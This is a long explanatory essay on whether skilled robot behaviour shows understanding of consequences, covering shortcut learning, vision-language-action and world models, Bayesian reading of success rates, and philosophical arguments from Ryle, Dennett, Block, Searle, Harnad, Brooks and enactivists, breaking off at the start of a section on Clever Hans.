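# Inferring understanding from the skilled behaviour of robots

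## What it would mean for a robot to understand what it does

A robot arm in a kitchen picks up a full glass of water, carries it over the counter and puts it on a shelf. It succeeds in nineteen of twenty attempts. People who watch will readily say that the arm knows what it is doing, and its builders may say so too. They are inferring understanding from skilled behaviour. This inference matters more as robots move into factories, homes and traffic, where people have to decide how far to rely on them. A success rate like the arm's is realistic. Google reports 96% for robots that sorted car parts on their own in a Mercedes-Benz pilot, according to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

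We can infer from nineteen successes at least that the arm will probably succeed again with the same glass, shelf and light. Skilled performance, in this sense, is success at a physical task under the conditions in which someone observed it. It is useful, but it may have a very simple explanation. Perhaps the arm always ends its movement at one spot, and the shelf happens to be there. Researchers call this a shortcut, a regularity in the training or test situation that allows success without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Real robots do take shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes control networks that, when faced with clutter in an unfamiliar layout, grasp any conspicuous object within reach, whatever the task. On a desk that holds only the right object, such a network would appear to be following its instructions.

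Understanding of consequences would be something more, and the phrase covers four abilities that can come apart.

Prediction is forecasting what an action will cause in the present situation, for example that water will run over the rim if the gripper tips the glass it is holding.

Counterfactual prediction is forecasting what would happen if the action or the conditions were different. For example, the same tip would spill nothing from an empty glass, and a glass set down gently would still slide off if the shelf sloped. A system can be capable of plain prediction without counterfactual prediction. A network trained only on full glasses might correctly forecast a spill whenever one is tipped, but also forecast spills from empty ones.

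Use in control means that a forecast determines which action the robot takes or withholds. If a screen next to the arm shows a flawless video of the coming spill while a separate program makes the arm tip the glass anyway, the forecast has no effect on what the arm does. An arm may also keep every glass level without any forecast, because people showed it how to carry glasses that way.

Grasping the significance of an outcome means appreciating why it matters. Water on a steel counter is a nuisance, water in a toaster is a hazard, and a glass that falls on a toddler is much worse. A robot could predict the path of each drop and splinter and still treat the three cases alike. This is the vaguest of the four abilities and probably the hardest to test, since a fixed rule ("stop when a person is within a metre") can produce the same caution in a robot that lacks this ability.

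None of this requires the robot to feel or experience anything. In *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024) reserve the "strong" sense of "understanding" for a subject that is aware of its own representations. They argue that a computer can solve a problem by following a sequence of steps without understanding it in that sense. Even if we accept their definition, we can still ask whether the arm forecasts the spill. Whether the arm is conscious is a separate question, and so is whether any behaviour, however skilled, could ever show understanding.

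### How present robots produce their movements

How much the nineteen successes are worth depends on what could have produced them. Much of current robot learning starts from demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Engineers then train a neural network to reproduce the commands, a method called behaviour cloning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as choosing the network's parameters so as to maximise

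Σ log π(a | h, g)

where a is the action that the demonstrator took, h is everything observed and done up to that moment, g is the task, and π is the probability that the network assigns to the action. The sum runs over all recorded moments. The spill appears nowhere in this formula as something to predict. Tipping the glass lowers the score because the demonstrators did not tip it, and for no other reason. Zhu also points out a practical weakness: once the robot runs by itself, its small errors carry it into situations that the demonstrations cover poorly, and there it makes larger errors.

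A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the glass on the shelf") into robot movements. Its builders usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on a huge amount of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) names RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 as the pioneers. RT-2 produces movements as tokens, the same kind of unit in which a language model produces words. Other VLAs generate continuous movements. Many networks output a short sequence of movements at a time, which keeps the motion coherent. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new VLA from Google DeepMind in November 2026.

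Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, doubt that training on images and text teaches a network about spills. They argue that such training teaches it what a glass is and what the instruction means, but that mass, friction and contact are revealed only when something pushes, grips or drops the object. This argument is stronger for the original vision-language model than for the finished VLA, because the robot recordings contain pushes and grips. *Magic-W0* (2026), which presents a competing kind of network, concedes that VLAs can learn physical interactions from the recordings, but says they do so implicitly, while fitting actions. The training rarely requires a VLA to predict what the actions not taken would have caused. Its design alone therefore does not show whether it contains a forecast of the spill.

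A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often given an action. It estimates p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the present observation o and a candidate action a. Engineers can give it "tip the glass" and "keep the glass level" in turn and compare the two predicted scenes. Hou and colleagues require that the predicted future change with the action in a way that helps the robot decide. A realistic video would still be useless for control if it showed the glass staying full however far the gripper tipped it. A good world model therefore comes close to prediction, and to counterfactual prediction about different actions. Whether it can also predict what would happen under different conditions, such as a sloping shelf, depends on what the training data held. The model cannot move the arm by itself, so another program has to try several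 candidate movements in it, compare the results and pick one.

World-action models combine the two jobs. Such a model is a robot control network that engineers train to predict future scenes as well as to choose movements. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, sort existing ones into four designs:

- A video model generates a film of the task going well, and a second network works out the movements that would make the film come true.
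- The second network reads intermediate features of the video model, and nobody waits for a finished film.
- One network generates future images and movements together.
- Predicting images serves only as an exercise during training. Engineers can remove the prediction branch before the robot goes to work.

The last design makes it harder to infer understanding from the label. Learning to predict may well have left something useful in the network, but there is no explicit forecast at run time to guide the arm. *Physical AI* (2026) gives two examples that show the difference. Cosmos Policy uses its predictions to evaluate candidate movements while the robot is running. GR-1 also learned to predict images but needs only its movement output by then, so someone would have to examine the network to find anything useful that remains from that training. Even when the forecasts are kept, existing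 world-action models predict almost nothing except what a camera can see, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) notes. This matters for handling glasses because one that is starting to slip inside a closed gripper looks much like one that is not.

Some developers also place a language-using planner above the movement controller. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a planner that talks with people, breaks a job into steps and hands each movement to a VLA below it. This arrangement can mislead an observer, because the planner may say that the robot will go slowly since the glass is full, while the VLA moves at whatever speed it learned from demonstrations. The statement is evidence about the planner, but it is evidence about the arm's movement only if the planner actually controls how the arm moves. The planner can also be wrong about what the arm has done. When it had to place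 a task's progress in one of five bands, from barely begun to nearly complete, it was right 57.4% of the time, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*.

### What a success rate measures

The task success rate is the share of attempts in which a robot completes the task. Someone first has to decide what counts as completion, for example whether a robot that releases a glass and leaves it standing on the shelf has failed if it spilled a few drops on the counter. An all-or-nothing score also leaves out partial success. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that none of five control networks completed any task on a humanoid, although some of them met a substantial part of the criteria on some tasks, such as carrying a box.

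Twenty attempts is also a small sample, so *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports its success rates with credible intervals, ranges that probably contain the true rate. For the glass, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 99%, assuming every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand.

More attempts would narrow that interval, but the rate would still apply to only one task. Innovation Post lists Google DeepMind's own results for Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo, fitted with one particular type of hand. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. Most people would treat these tasks as requiring the same know-how. Anyone who credited the robot with that know-how after seeing only the unscrewing would have greatly overestimated its ability to screw a bulb in.

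Success rate is the dominant measure in the field, but Chen and colleagues argue that it cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. A higher rate may mean that the robot copes better with physical variation, though it may equally mean that the network matches instructions to objects better or that the test resembles the training data more closely.

### Comparing two explanations

The problem is easier to handle as a comparison between hypotheses than as a question with a yes or no answer. Take two explanations of the nineteen successes. On the first, the arm forecasts what will happen to the glass at a given spot on the shelf and chooses the spot accordingly (prediction plus use in control). On the second, it always puts the glass where the demonstrators put it. Call these "understanding" and "shortcut". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of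 evidence, then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(behaviour | understanding) / P(behaviour | shortcut)

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the robot understands what it does rather than relies on a shortcut. The posterior odds are the same odds after the test. The fraction is the only part of the formula that comes from the test, and it compares how probable the observed behaviour is under each explanation.

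The numbers in this example are invented. If the prior odds are 1 to 4 and both explanations predict 95% success on the usual shelf, each success multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, which is 1. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 4 after nineteen successes, and would stay there after nineteen thousand. The one failure doesn't change them either, because it multiplies them by 0.05/0.05.

Now somebody changes the shelf so that the board slopes at the usual spot and is level at the other end. An arm that predicts the slide will move to the level end and succeed, say, 90% of the time. An arm that uses the shortcut will put the glass on the slope, where friction holds it in place 30% of the time.

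| Observation | Probability if understanding | Probability if shortcut | Odds multiply by | Odds, starting from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the usual shelf | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| One success on a changed shelf | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Three independent successes on changed shelves | 0.729 | 0.027 | 27 | 27 to 4 |
| One failure on a changed shelf | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1/7 | 1 to 28 |

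If these are the only two explanations, odds of 27 to 4 correspond to a probability of about 87%, up from 20%. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 100 would reach only 27 to 100, or about 21%, so two reasonable people can watch the same three successes and still disagree. A failure shifts the odds more than a success does here, because an arm that forecasts the slide should seldom fail.

The third row applies only if the successes are independent. If the board happens to be rough enough to hold a glass, it will hold one every time, so the second and third successes on it add almost no evidence. To get the factor of 27, the tester needs to make different changes, such as a slope, then a wet patch, then a loose end.

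The change also has to be of the right kind. Chen and colleagues propose calling a capability physical if the task keeps its meaning when the physical conditions vary, but success requires a different action. The sloping shelf meets this criterion, since "put the glass on the shelf" still means the same thing. So do the cubes in *PhyDEX* (2026), which look identical but differ in their physical properties. Current control networks fail with these cubes in most trials.

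In practice, the 30% is the hard number to estimate, because one has to know which shortcuts are available to the robot. That depends on training data that outsiders seldom see in full. Chen and colleagues warn that an object may be absent from the robot recordings but common in the internet images used for earlier training. If the demonstrators had sometimes used the level end of sloping shelves, the arm could copy that as well. The probability of success under the shortcut might then be 90% instead of 30%, and success on the sloping shelf would multiply the odds of understanding by 1, leaving them unchanged.

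A favourable result is also evidence only about the ability and conditions that the test varied. An arm that avoids slopes may know nothing about wet patches, and neither skill is evidence about whether it understands that falling glass can hurt a person.

### Trust, deference and overtrust

What people infer about the arm affects what they let it do. Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what is needed of it. Deference is acting on the system's judgement instead of one's own, as when somebody suspects that the shelf is loose but lets the arm reach for it anyway. Overtrust is trusting a system to do more than it can.

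People can have good reason to trust a robot that doesn't understand what it does. If a robot arm succeeds nineteen times in twenty in a kitchen where nothing ever changes, it is reasonable to expect it to succeed the next time, even if it relies on a shortcut, though a household may find one failure in twenty too many. It is dangerous to take those successes as proof that the arm knows about glasses and shelves, and so let it work above a cot.

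## Philosophical arguments about behaviour, bodies and understanding

Anyone who lets a robot arm work above a cot is inferring what it knows from what it does. Some philosophers consider this a small step, because they think knowing how to do something largely consists in doing it well in a wide range of circumstances. Others deny that any performance could settle what a machine knows, because that also depends on how the machine produces the performance or on whether anything is at stake for it. Most of the arguments against robot understanding concern meaning (what a robot's internal states are about) or significance (why an outcome matters). They leave open whether an arm predicts a spill and uses the prediction to guide its movements, which researchers can test.

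### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently always means first considering some rule or fact and then putting it into practice. Suppose that a waiter sets down a full glass intelligently only if he first considers the rule "use a level surface". He can consider rules well or badly. For example, he might think of a rule about stacking plates, or of the right rule at the wrong moment. So his considering would have to be intelligent too, which would take an earlier act of considering, and so on without end, and he could never set down the glass intelligently. Since waiters do set down glasses intelligently, Ryle concluded that the intelligence can lie in the action itself. He distinguished knowing how (to carry a glass) from knowing that (water runs downhill).

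This means a VLA can be skilled without containing anything like a sentence about spills. But Ryle required more than correct performance. A circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly and a good clock keeps time, yet he called neither intelligent. His example of skill was a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests the ground and is ready for a slip. Skill shows in movements that vary with the circumstances, unlike the repeated movements that drill produces.

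Ryle took a skill to be a disposition, like brittleness. Block (1981) explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that, for Ryle, a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, not the cause of its breaking. Know-how would then be a fact about what the arm would do on a sloping board, on a wet one and so on, and nineteen successes on one level shelf are a very small sample of that behaviour. Ryle's account covers the outward side of use in control, so an arm that coped with every change would count as skilled whether or not it contained a forecast.

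In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view, intellectualism, which holds that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They began with grammar. Somebody who knows where to buy milk knows, of some place, that it is a place to buy milk. Similarly, somebody who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of moving, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle. Because a person can watch a cyclist, think "that is a way to ride", and still have no idea how to do it, Stanley and Williamson added that the rider must think of the way of moving in a special, practical manner.

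Stanley and Williamson escaped Ryle's regress by denying that people have to consider a piece of knowledge in order to use it. Most of us know that turning the knob and pushing will open a door, and we use that knowledge without thinking about it. They also argued that knowledge can outlast ability, since a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play. Ryle's defenders reply that this theory depends entirely on the idea of a practical manner of thinking, which looks like skill under another name.

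If the intellectualists are right, an arm that knows how to put down a glass has an internal state representing that moving in this way leaves the glass standing, which is close to a prediction. The pianist example is also a reason not to read too much into failure, because an arm with a worn gripper may drop glasses that it "knows" how to hold. Neither side objects to testing the arm on changed shelves, but they disagree about whether a pass would show only a skill, or also knowledge that the skill depends on.

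### Treating a machine as if it had reasons

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett considered how observers predict a system's behaviour. An engineer could predict the arm's next movement from its voltages and masses, or from what its builders designed it to do. An onlooker could instead assume that the arm wants the glass to stay whole and believes that the left end of the board slopes, and so predict that it will go to the right. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that if people can reliably make many predictions about a system's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires, then it has them, and there is no further fact to look for.

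This is stricter than it sounds. Dennett pointed out that we could credit a lectern with a wish to stay where it is, but this wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its weight. Similarly, crediting the arm with understanding adds nothing until somebody changes its shelf, because until then we can predict its movements just as well from the shortcut.

Searle (1980) objected to this way of thinking in *Minds, brains, and programs*, though his target there was the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written that even thermostats can have beliefs. Searle argued that if having a mind depended on how an observer chose to look at a thing, anybody could treat hurricanes as minds and people as mindless. Dennett answered that the patterns in behaviour are real, and that an observer who refused to see people as having beliefs would miss those patterns.

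Dennett later called skill without understanding "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he wrote that termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan, whereas Antoni Gaudí had drawings for a church that looks rather like a termite mound. A pocket calculator adds correctly without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built up from competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that Gaudí had and termites lack.

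One of those competences is trying out an action internally before doing it. Dennett called animals that can do this "Popperian creatures", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who spoke of letting our hypotheses die in our stead. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, connect the idea with forward models, which predict the next sensory state from the current one and a motor command. A robot that compares candidate movements in a world model and acts on the result would count as Popperian. For Dennett, then, prediction, counterfactual prediction and the use of predictions to control action are all steps towards comprehension, and grasp of significance would consist of further competences.

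Searle granted that people understand some languages better than others, but insisted that a computer's understanding is zero, like a car's. A defender of Dennett's view can ask what is still missing once a machine has all the competences. Telling a household that a robot "partly understands" helps them choose one only if someone names the competences. The phrase could mean that the robot's arm predicts spills but does nothing to prevent them, or that it avoids them only on level shelves.

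### A machine that looks up its answers

Block set out to show that no amount of sensible behaviour guarantees intelligence. His target was a definition that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that definition, a machine is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. His counterexample goes like this:

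1. In an hour, people can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. A huge team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
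4. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one, types the fourth sentence, and continues in this way for the hour.

Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it responds sensibly to everything. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. In his view, some kinds of processing rule intelligence out, but a machine doesn't have to think as people do to be intelligent. He would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology worked on quite different principles.

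Block extended the argument to robots. If a robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, there are finitely many possible pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. The programmers could in principle store a movement for each sequence. An arm built this way would go to the level end of a sloping board and avoid wet patches and loose ends. It would never forecast anything, because the programmers would have done all the forecasting beforehand. The example therefore counts against inferring any of the four abilities from behaviour alone, even if the behaviour is perfect under every change a tester could think of.

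Block also gives a more everyday example, in which Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His play only echoes the grandmasters' intelligence. A teleoperated robot similarly relays its operator's intelligence, much as a two-way radio relays a speaker's. A network trained on demonstrations is harder to classify, because it also produces movements for scenes that nobody recorded. Block allows that if engineers gave a machine general means of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then showed would be its own.

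The obvious objection is that the table would be too large, and Block raised it himself. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred such sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted more carefully. He allowed the judge only short messages, built mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and still got more than 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is far smaller than any known particle), so a table for even one turn would not fit in it. He estimated that an interview of fifty exchanges would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, though his own figures give a larger number.

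A robot's lookup table would be even larger. If the arm had a camera with only 25 by 25 cells, each either black or white, there would be 2⁶²⁵ possible pictures, or about 10¹⁸⁸. That is again more than the universe could hold, and it covers only a single moment. Most of these pictures would never occur in a kitchen, but a real camera has far more cells, records many shades and takes a new picture several times a second.

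Block replied that he needs only the logical possibility of the machine, because his opponents were offering a definition and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. That seems right, but a logical possibility is a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine somebody has actually built understands. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never proposed a definition and needed only a test that works in the real world. In the odds formula for comparing explanations, a complete table predicts every success at least as well as understanding does, so success can never count against it, but its prior probability is practically zero.

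The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has defended behavioural tests on similar grounds. In *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007), he observes that philosophers usually call the test insufficient, but that it would seem like "orneriness" not to credit a machine that really passed with intelligence. In a later post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he presents a paper arguing that no machine could pass by memorising.

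Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes how critics of Searle have used the point that a lookup table would be too large to pass the Turing test. To explain how a compact and efficient program passes, they say, we would have to suppose that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but will not commit himself to it as a claim about minds, because it would make sentience depend on how fast a program's demands grow with the length of the conversation. Block replied that anyone who excludes the table because of its size has set a condition on what goes on inside the machine, which is what he had been arguing for. Both sides can agree that good behaviour across a wide range of situations is evidence about the processing that produced it, though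 they disagree about what that processing is.

McDermott also denied that the table would be as stupid as a toaster. He imagines that scientists one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, and that people are willing to credit it with thoughts. Programmers often speed up a program by computing results in advance and storing them. If this process is automated and carried to the limit, it produces the table. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should also grant them to the optimised version. Even if he is right about thoughts in general, his reply does not help much with use in control, because nothing in the finished table compares the outcomes of two movements. The program made those comparisons once, while it was filling the table.

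In practice, a robot could pass a narrow test with only a partial lookup table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes lookup as a way of minimising inference by using more memory, and narrow tests need little memory. If a tester varies ten features of the kitchen, such as the slope of the board and the shape of the glass, with five settings each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about ten million. An ordinary memory card can hold a movement for each. With thirty features, there are about 10²¹ combinations. The size objection therefore supports the inference to understanding only where a test covers far more situations than developers could have stored or demonstrated. Even then, a crude shortcut can cover any number of combinations in which the same movement works.

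Language models have made part of this dispute less hypothetical. In 2013, McDermott wrote that no program had come close to passing the Turing test. *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* (2025) cites an experiment with formal versions of the test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in over 70% of cases. The model is far too small to be a complete lookup table. But the test covered only conversation, and the review is right that we can't judge a system's capacity for the goal-driven movement that robots need from its verbal ability.

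### The Chinese Room and the robot reply

Block's example concerns one way of producing behaviour, but Searle wanted an argument that would cover every program. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside hand in a story and some questions about it, also in Chinese. He uses the rules to match these characters with others, which he hands out. Without his knowing it, they are answers as good as a native speaker's. The story might be about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt. Asked whether the man ate it, Searle returns the characters for "no" without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger.

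Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program, but he does not understand Chinese. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese. The same would hold for any other program, since he could also follow its rules without understanding Chinese. He calls what is missing intentionality, the property of being about something.

Several researchers at Berkeley answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, understands. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the steps in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. The researchers could say that there are now two systems in one head. Searle answered that the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle", and he accused them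 of assuming what they had to prove. The same charge can be made against Searle, because moving from "the man does not understand" to "nothing here understands" requires assuming that a system cannot have an ability which the person running it lacks.

The robot reply, which Searle attributes to people at Yale, bears most directly on the kitchen arm. Its proponents claim that a computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about and hammer nails. Searle first noted that they concede that handling symbols is not enough without causal links to the outside world. He then imagined his room inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he does not know this. He would make the robot carry glasses across a kitchen without knowing that there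 was a kitchen. This description fits some present robots quite well, such as RT-2, which produces tokens that encode its movements.

Searle nevertheless conceded that if a robot behaved like a human being over a large range of situations, it would be rational and indeed irresistible to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He said we do the same with apes and dogs, partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are. But he held that we would stop crediting the robot with a mind as soon as we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. A critic can object that neuroscience may one day account for everything a person does, cell by cell, and that nobody would then stop crediting people with minds. Searle answers that brains have causal powers that produce understanding,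 which a program as such lacks. He doesn't say what these powers are, though he calls it an empirical question which materials could have them.

If forecasting only means having an internal state that corresponds to what will happen and changes with the action, the Chinese Room does not show that a robot cannot forecast or use forecasts to control its movements. The man in the robot's head could follow rules for running a world model, compare the symbols for the outcomes of tipping a glass of water and keeping it level, and hand out the symbols for the movement that keeps the water in the glass. Searle would add that these symbols are a forecast only for people who can read them. One can accept this and still investigate whether the robot avoids spills, and whether it does so by comparing outcomes.

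The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted the Chinese Room but drew a different lesson from it. Hooijmans and Keijzer (2007), in *Robotics, Biological Grounding and the Fregean Tradition*, explain that Searle blamed symbol manipulation itself, while Harnad blamed the missing connection between the symbols and the world. They quote Harnad's 1990 formulation, in which the meaning of a computer's symbols is parasitic on meanings in our heads, like the meaning of the words in a book. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols could get a meaning that does not depend on us. He proposed to connect symbols to the world through sensors and neural networks that learn to recognise patterns, so that a symbol for "glass" would depend on what glasses look like.

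Searle's reply about the camera works less well here, because turning light into an electrical signal is a physical process, not rule-following based on the shapes of symbols. A man who receives the finished symbols therefore does only part of what the robot does. Searle could answer that the remaining part adds no understanding either. The two sides would then disagree about what meaning is. If a state means "full glass" because full glasses reliably cause it and it guides what the robot does with them, Harnad's robot has meaning, but causal links may never be enough if meaning has to be there for the system itself.

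Grounding helps with prediction, because a forecast of a spill is useless unless something connects it to actual water. But grounding isn't the same as prediction, since a robot's detector may recognise full glasses perfectly even if the robot can't predict what happens when one tips.

Harnad also proposed a bodily version of Turing's test, the Total Turing Test. As McDermott quotes it, the candidate must be able to do everything that real people can do "in the real world of objects and people", and no person may be able to tell the difference. Passing would require a great deal of prediction and its use in control, in situations that nobody had listed, so a pass would be strong evidence of both. McDermott doubts that anyone has worked out the rules. A robot that believed it was a person might wonder why it never gets thirsty, and a robot that knew it wasn't would have to lie and pretend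 to use the bathroom. The test is also all or nothing. The kitchen arm would fail because it looks like an arm, and that failure wouldn't show whether it understands spills.

### Skill without a model

Searle and Harnad were arguing about machines that manipulate symbols. From the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that largely did without symbols. In a passage that Hoffmann and Pfeifer quote, he reports that for very simple intelligence explicit models "simply get in the way", and that a robot does better "to use the world as its own model". His robots had several layers of control running in parallel, each connecting sensors to motors in a fairly simple way. Such a robot doesn't need a map that shows a chair, because its sensors respond to the chair whenever it is near enough to matter.

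Valentino Braitenberg had designed even simpler vehicles, with sensors wired straight to the motors. One has two light sensors at the front, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When a light is to the left, the left sensor speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns left. It seems to hunt the light, although only two wires connect its sensors to its motors.

Tad McGeer's passive dynamic walker of 1990 has two legs but no torso, sensors, motors or electronics, and it can walk down a gentle slope. Hoffmann and Pfeifer attribute this entirely to the incline and the mechanics, chiefly the lengths of the leg segments, the distribution of mass, the shape of the feet and the friction. They also describe self-stabilisation, in which the mechanics of a well-designed walking machine correct small disturbances without any controller. A spectator could easily think that such a machine notices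 it is about to fall and acts to prevent it.

The walker is convincing proof that a body can produce skill without any model of outcomes, because it has no part that could hold a forecast. It is not evidence about robots that do have such parts. Its skill is also narrow because it depends on the right kind of slope. Steven Collins and colleagues (2005) got a similar machine to walk on level ground by adding a few motors and sensors and a reflex-like controller. Hoffmann and Pfeifer stress that most real-world tasks need active movement of this sort, and that purely reactive machines are confined to the here and now and cannot predict future events. A reactive arm could level the glass whenever it tilts, but it could not compare two routes across the kitchen before setting out.

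This matters when testing a robot, because observers can credit the controller with work done by the body's mechanics. If the arm carried its glass in a pivoting cradle, gravity, not the network, would keep the glass upright. In *Are Robots Embodied?*, Ziemke mentions a wheeled robot whose builders set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to particular sound frequencies. A tester can separate the contributions of body and controller by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

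There is a separate dispute about whether skill of this kind amounts to anything more. The philosopher David Kirsh expressed his doubts about Brooks's programme in the title of his 1991 paper, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* Hooijmans and Keijzer think he conceded too much, because they find it absurd to suppose that the robots had already reached the level of an earwig. A six-legged robot may resemble an insect only to the people observing it.

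Robots that run on large pretrained networks have again moved away from Brooks's approach. *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* argues that in such robots the body is little more than input and output equipment for a reasoning machine that learned passively from data. The review instead proposes a "baby" robot that gathers its own experience by acting alongside people, though it says both approaches are far from practical use. If this description of present robots is right, the passive walker is a less likely model for them, and more of their skill must come from the network.

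### Whether anything can matter to a robot

Having a body does little by itself to show that a robot understands. Ziemke distinguishes five notions of embodiment. The broadest requires only that a thing and its surroundings affect each other, so a granite outcrop in the Antarctic wind would count as embodied. On the strictest, only living bodies count. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued early in the twentieth century that a watchmaker assembles a watch from finished parts, whereas an animal grows from a single cell and can repair itself. He also argued that a machine works by rules people have put into it.

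Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, build on this tradition. They ask how features of the world could be significant from the perspective of the system itself, and not just for its designers or observers. Their answer belongs to the enactive approach, which treats cognition as something that living beings do in keeping themselves alive. One can set out the argument as follows:

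1. Something is significant to a system only if it can be good or bad for that system.
2. It can be good or bad for the system only if the system keeps itself in existence by its own activity, and could fail to. (Froese and Ziemke call this constitutive autonomy.)
3. The system must also regulate its behaviour according to how well it is managing. (They call this adaptivity.)
4. Present robots do not produce and maintain themselves, and sensors and motors make no difference to that.
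5. So nothing is significant to present robots.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets the conditions, because sugar is food only in relation to what the bacterium must do to stay alive. A broken glass changes nothing for the kitchen arm. Froese and Ziemke agree that a system must sense and move in order to have meaning, but they deny that this is enough. They want AI that helps to explain natural minds, and they grant that the limitation might not matter for engineering. They do not rule out machines that meet both conditions, and they offer design principles for building them.

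Functionalists reject the second step. Functionalism, in Block's summary, is the view that mental states are definable in terms of their causal roles, so it makes no difference what a system is made of or how it came about. If a robot could sense its battery level and the wear on its joints, learn which situations drain the battery, and change its plans accordingly, a low battery would do much of what hunger does in an animal. Functionalists would question the enactivist's further requirement that the robot build and repair itself, since a patient on dialysis depends on a machine to stay alive and things still matter to her as much as to anyone.

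An enactivist can answer that the patient's cells are still producing and replacing one another, whereas the robot's "hunger" is a number to which an engineer attached a rule, and a robot with a flat battery doesn't die but is recharged. The functionalist will reply that people did not choose their hunger either, since evolution gave it to them. It is hard to see what behaviour could settle this, because an engineer could in principle give a robot any caution that a living thing displays. The argument does not undermine claims about a robot's prediction, counterfactual prediction or use in control, which Froese and Ziemke do not need to deny.

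Even if the enactivists are right, a robot that had to keep itself in existence would have a reason to look after its battery, but not necessarily to protect the toddler under the shelf. Bacteria meet both enactive conditions, yet have no concern for others. A parent needs a robot arm that treats a glass over a cot differently from a glass over a steel counter, and that makes similar distinctions for hazards nobody listed in advance. Researchers can test for this sensitivity without first deciding whether harm matters to the arm.

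## Experiments on animals and infants

Horses, monkeys and babies cannot say what they know, so psychologists had to infer understanding from behaviour long before robot arms existed. They change the situation so that a subject that understands it would act differently from one that relies on a shortcut. People who test robots have borrowed many of these designs. For example, they remove an object and check whether the robot still grasps at the empty spot. They can also use what psychologists have learned about how such tests go wrong.

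### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. He seemed to read numerals, add, work out the day of the week for a given date and name musical notes. Thousands of spectators watched him, including professional animal trainers, and none of them found a signal that could be giving him the answers.

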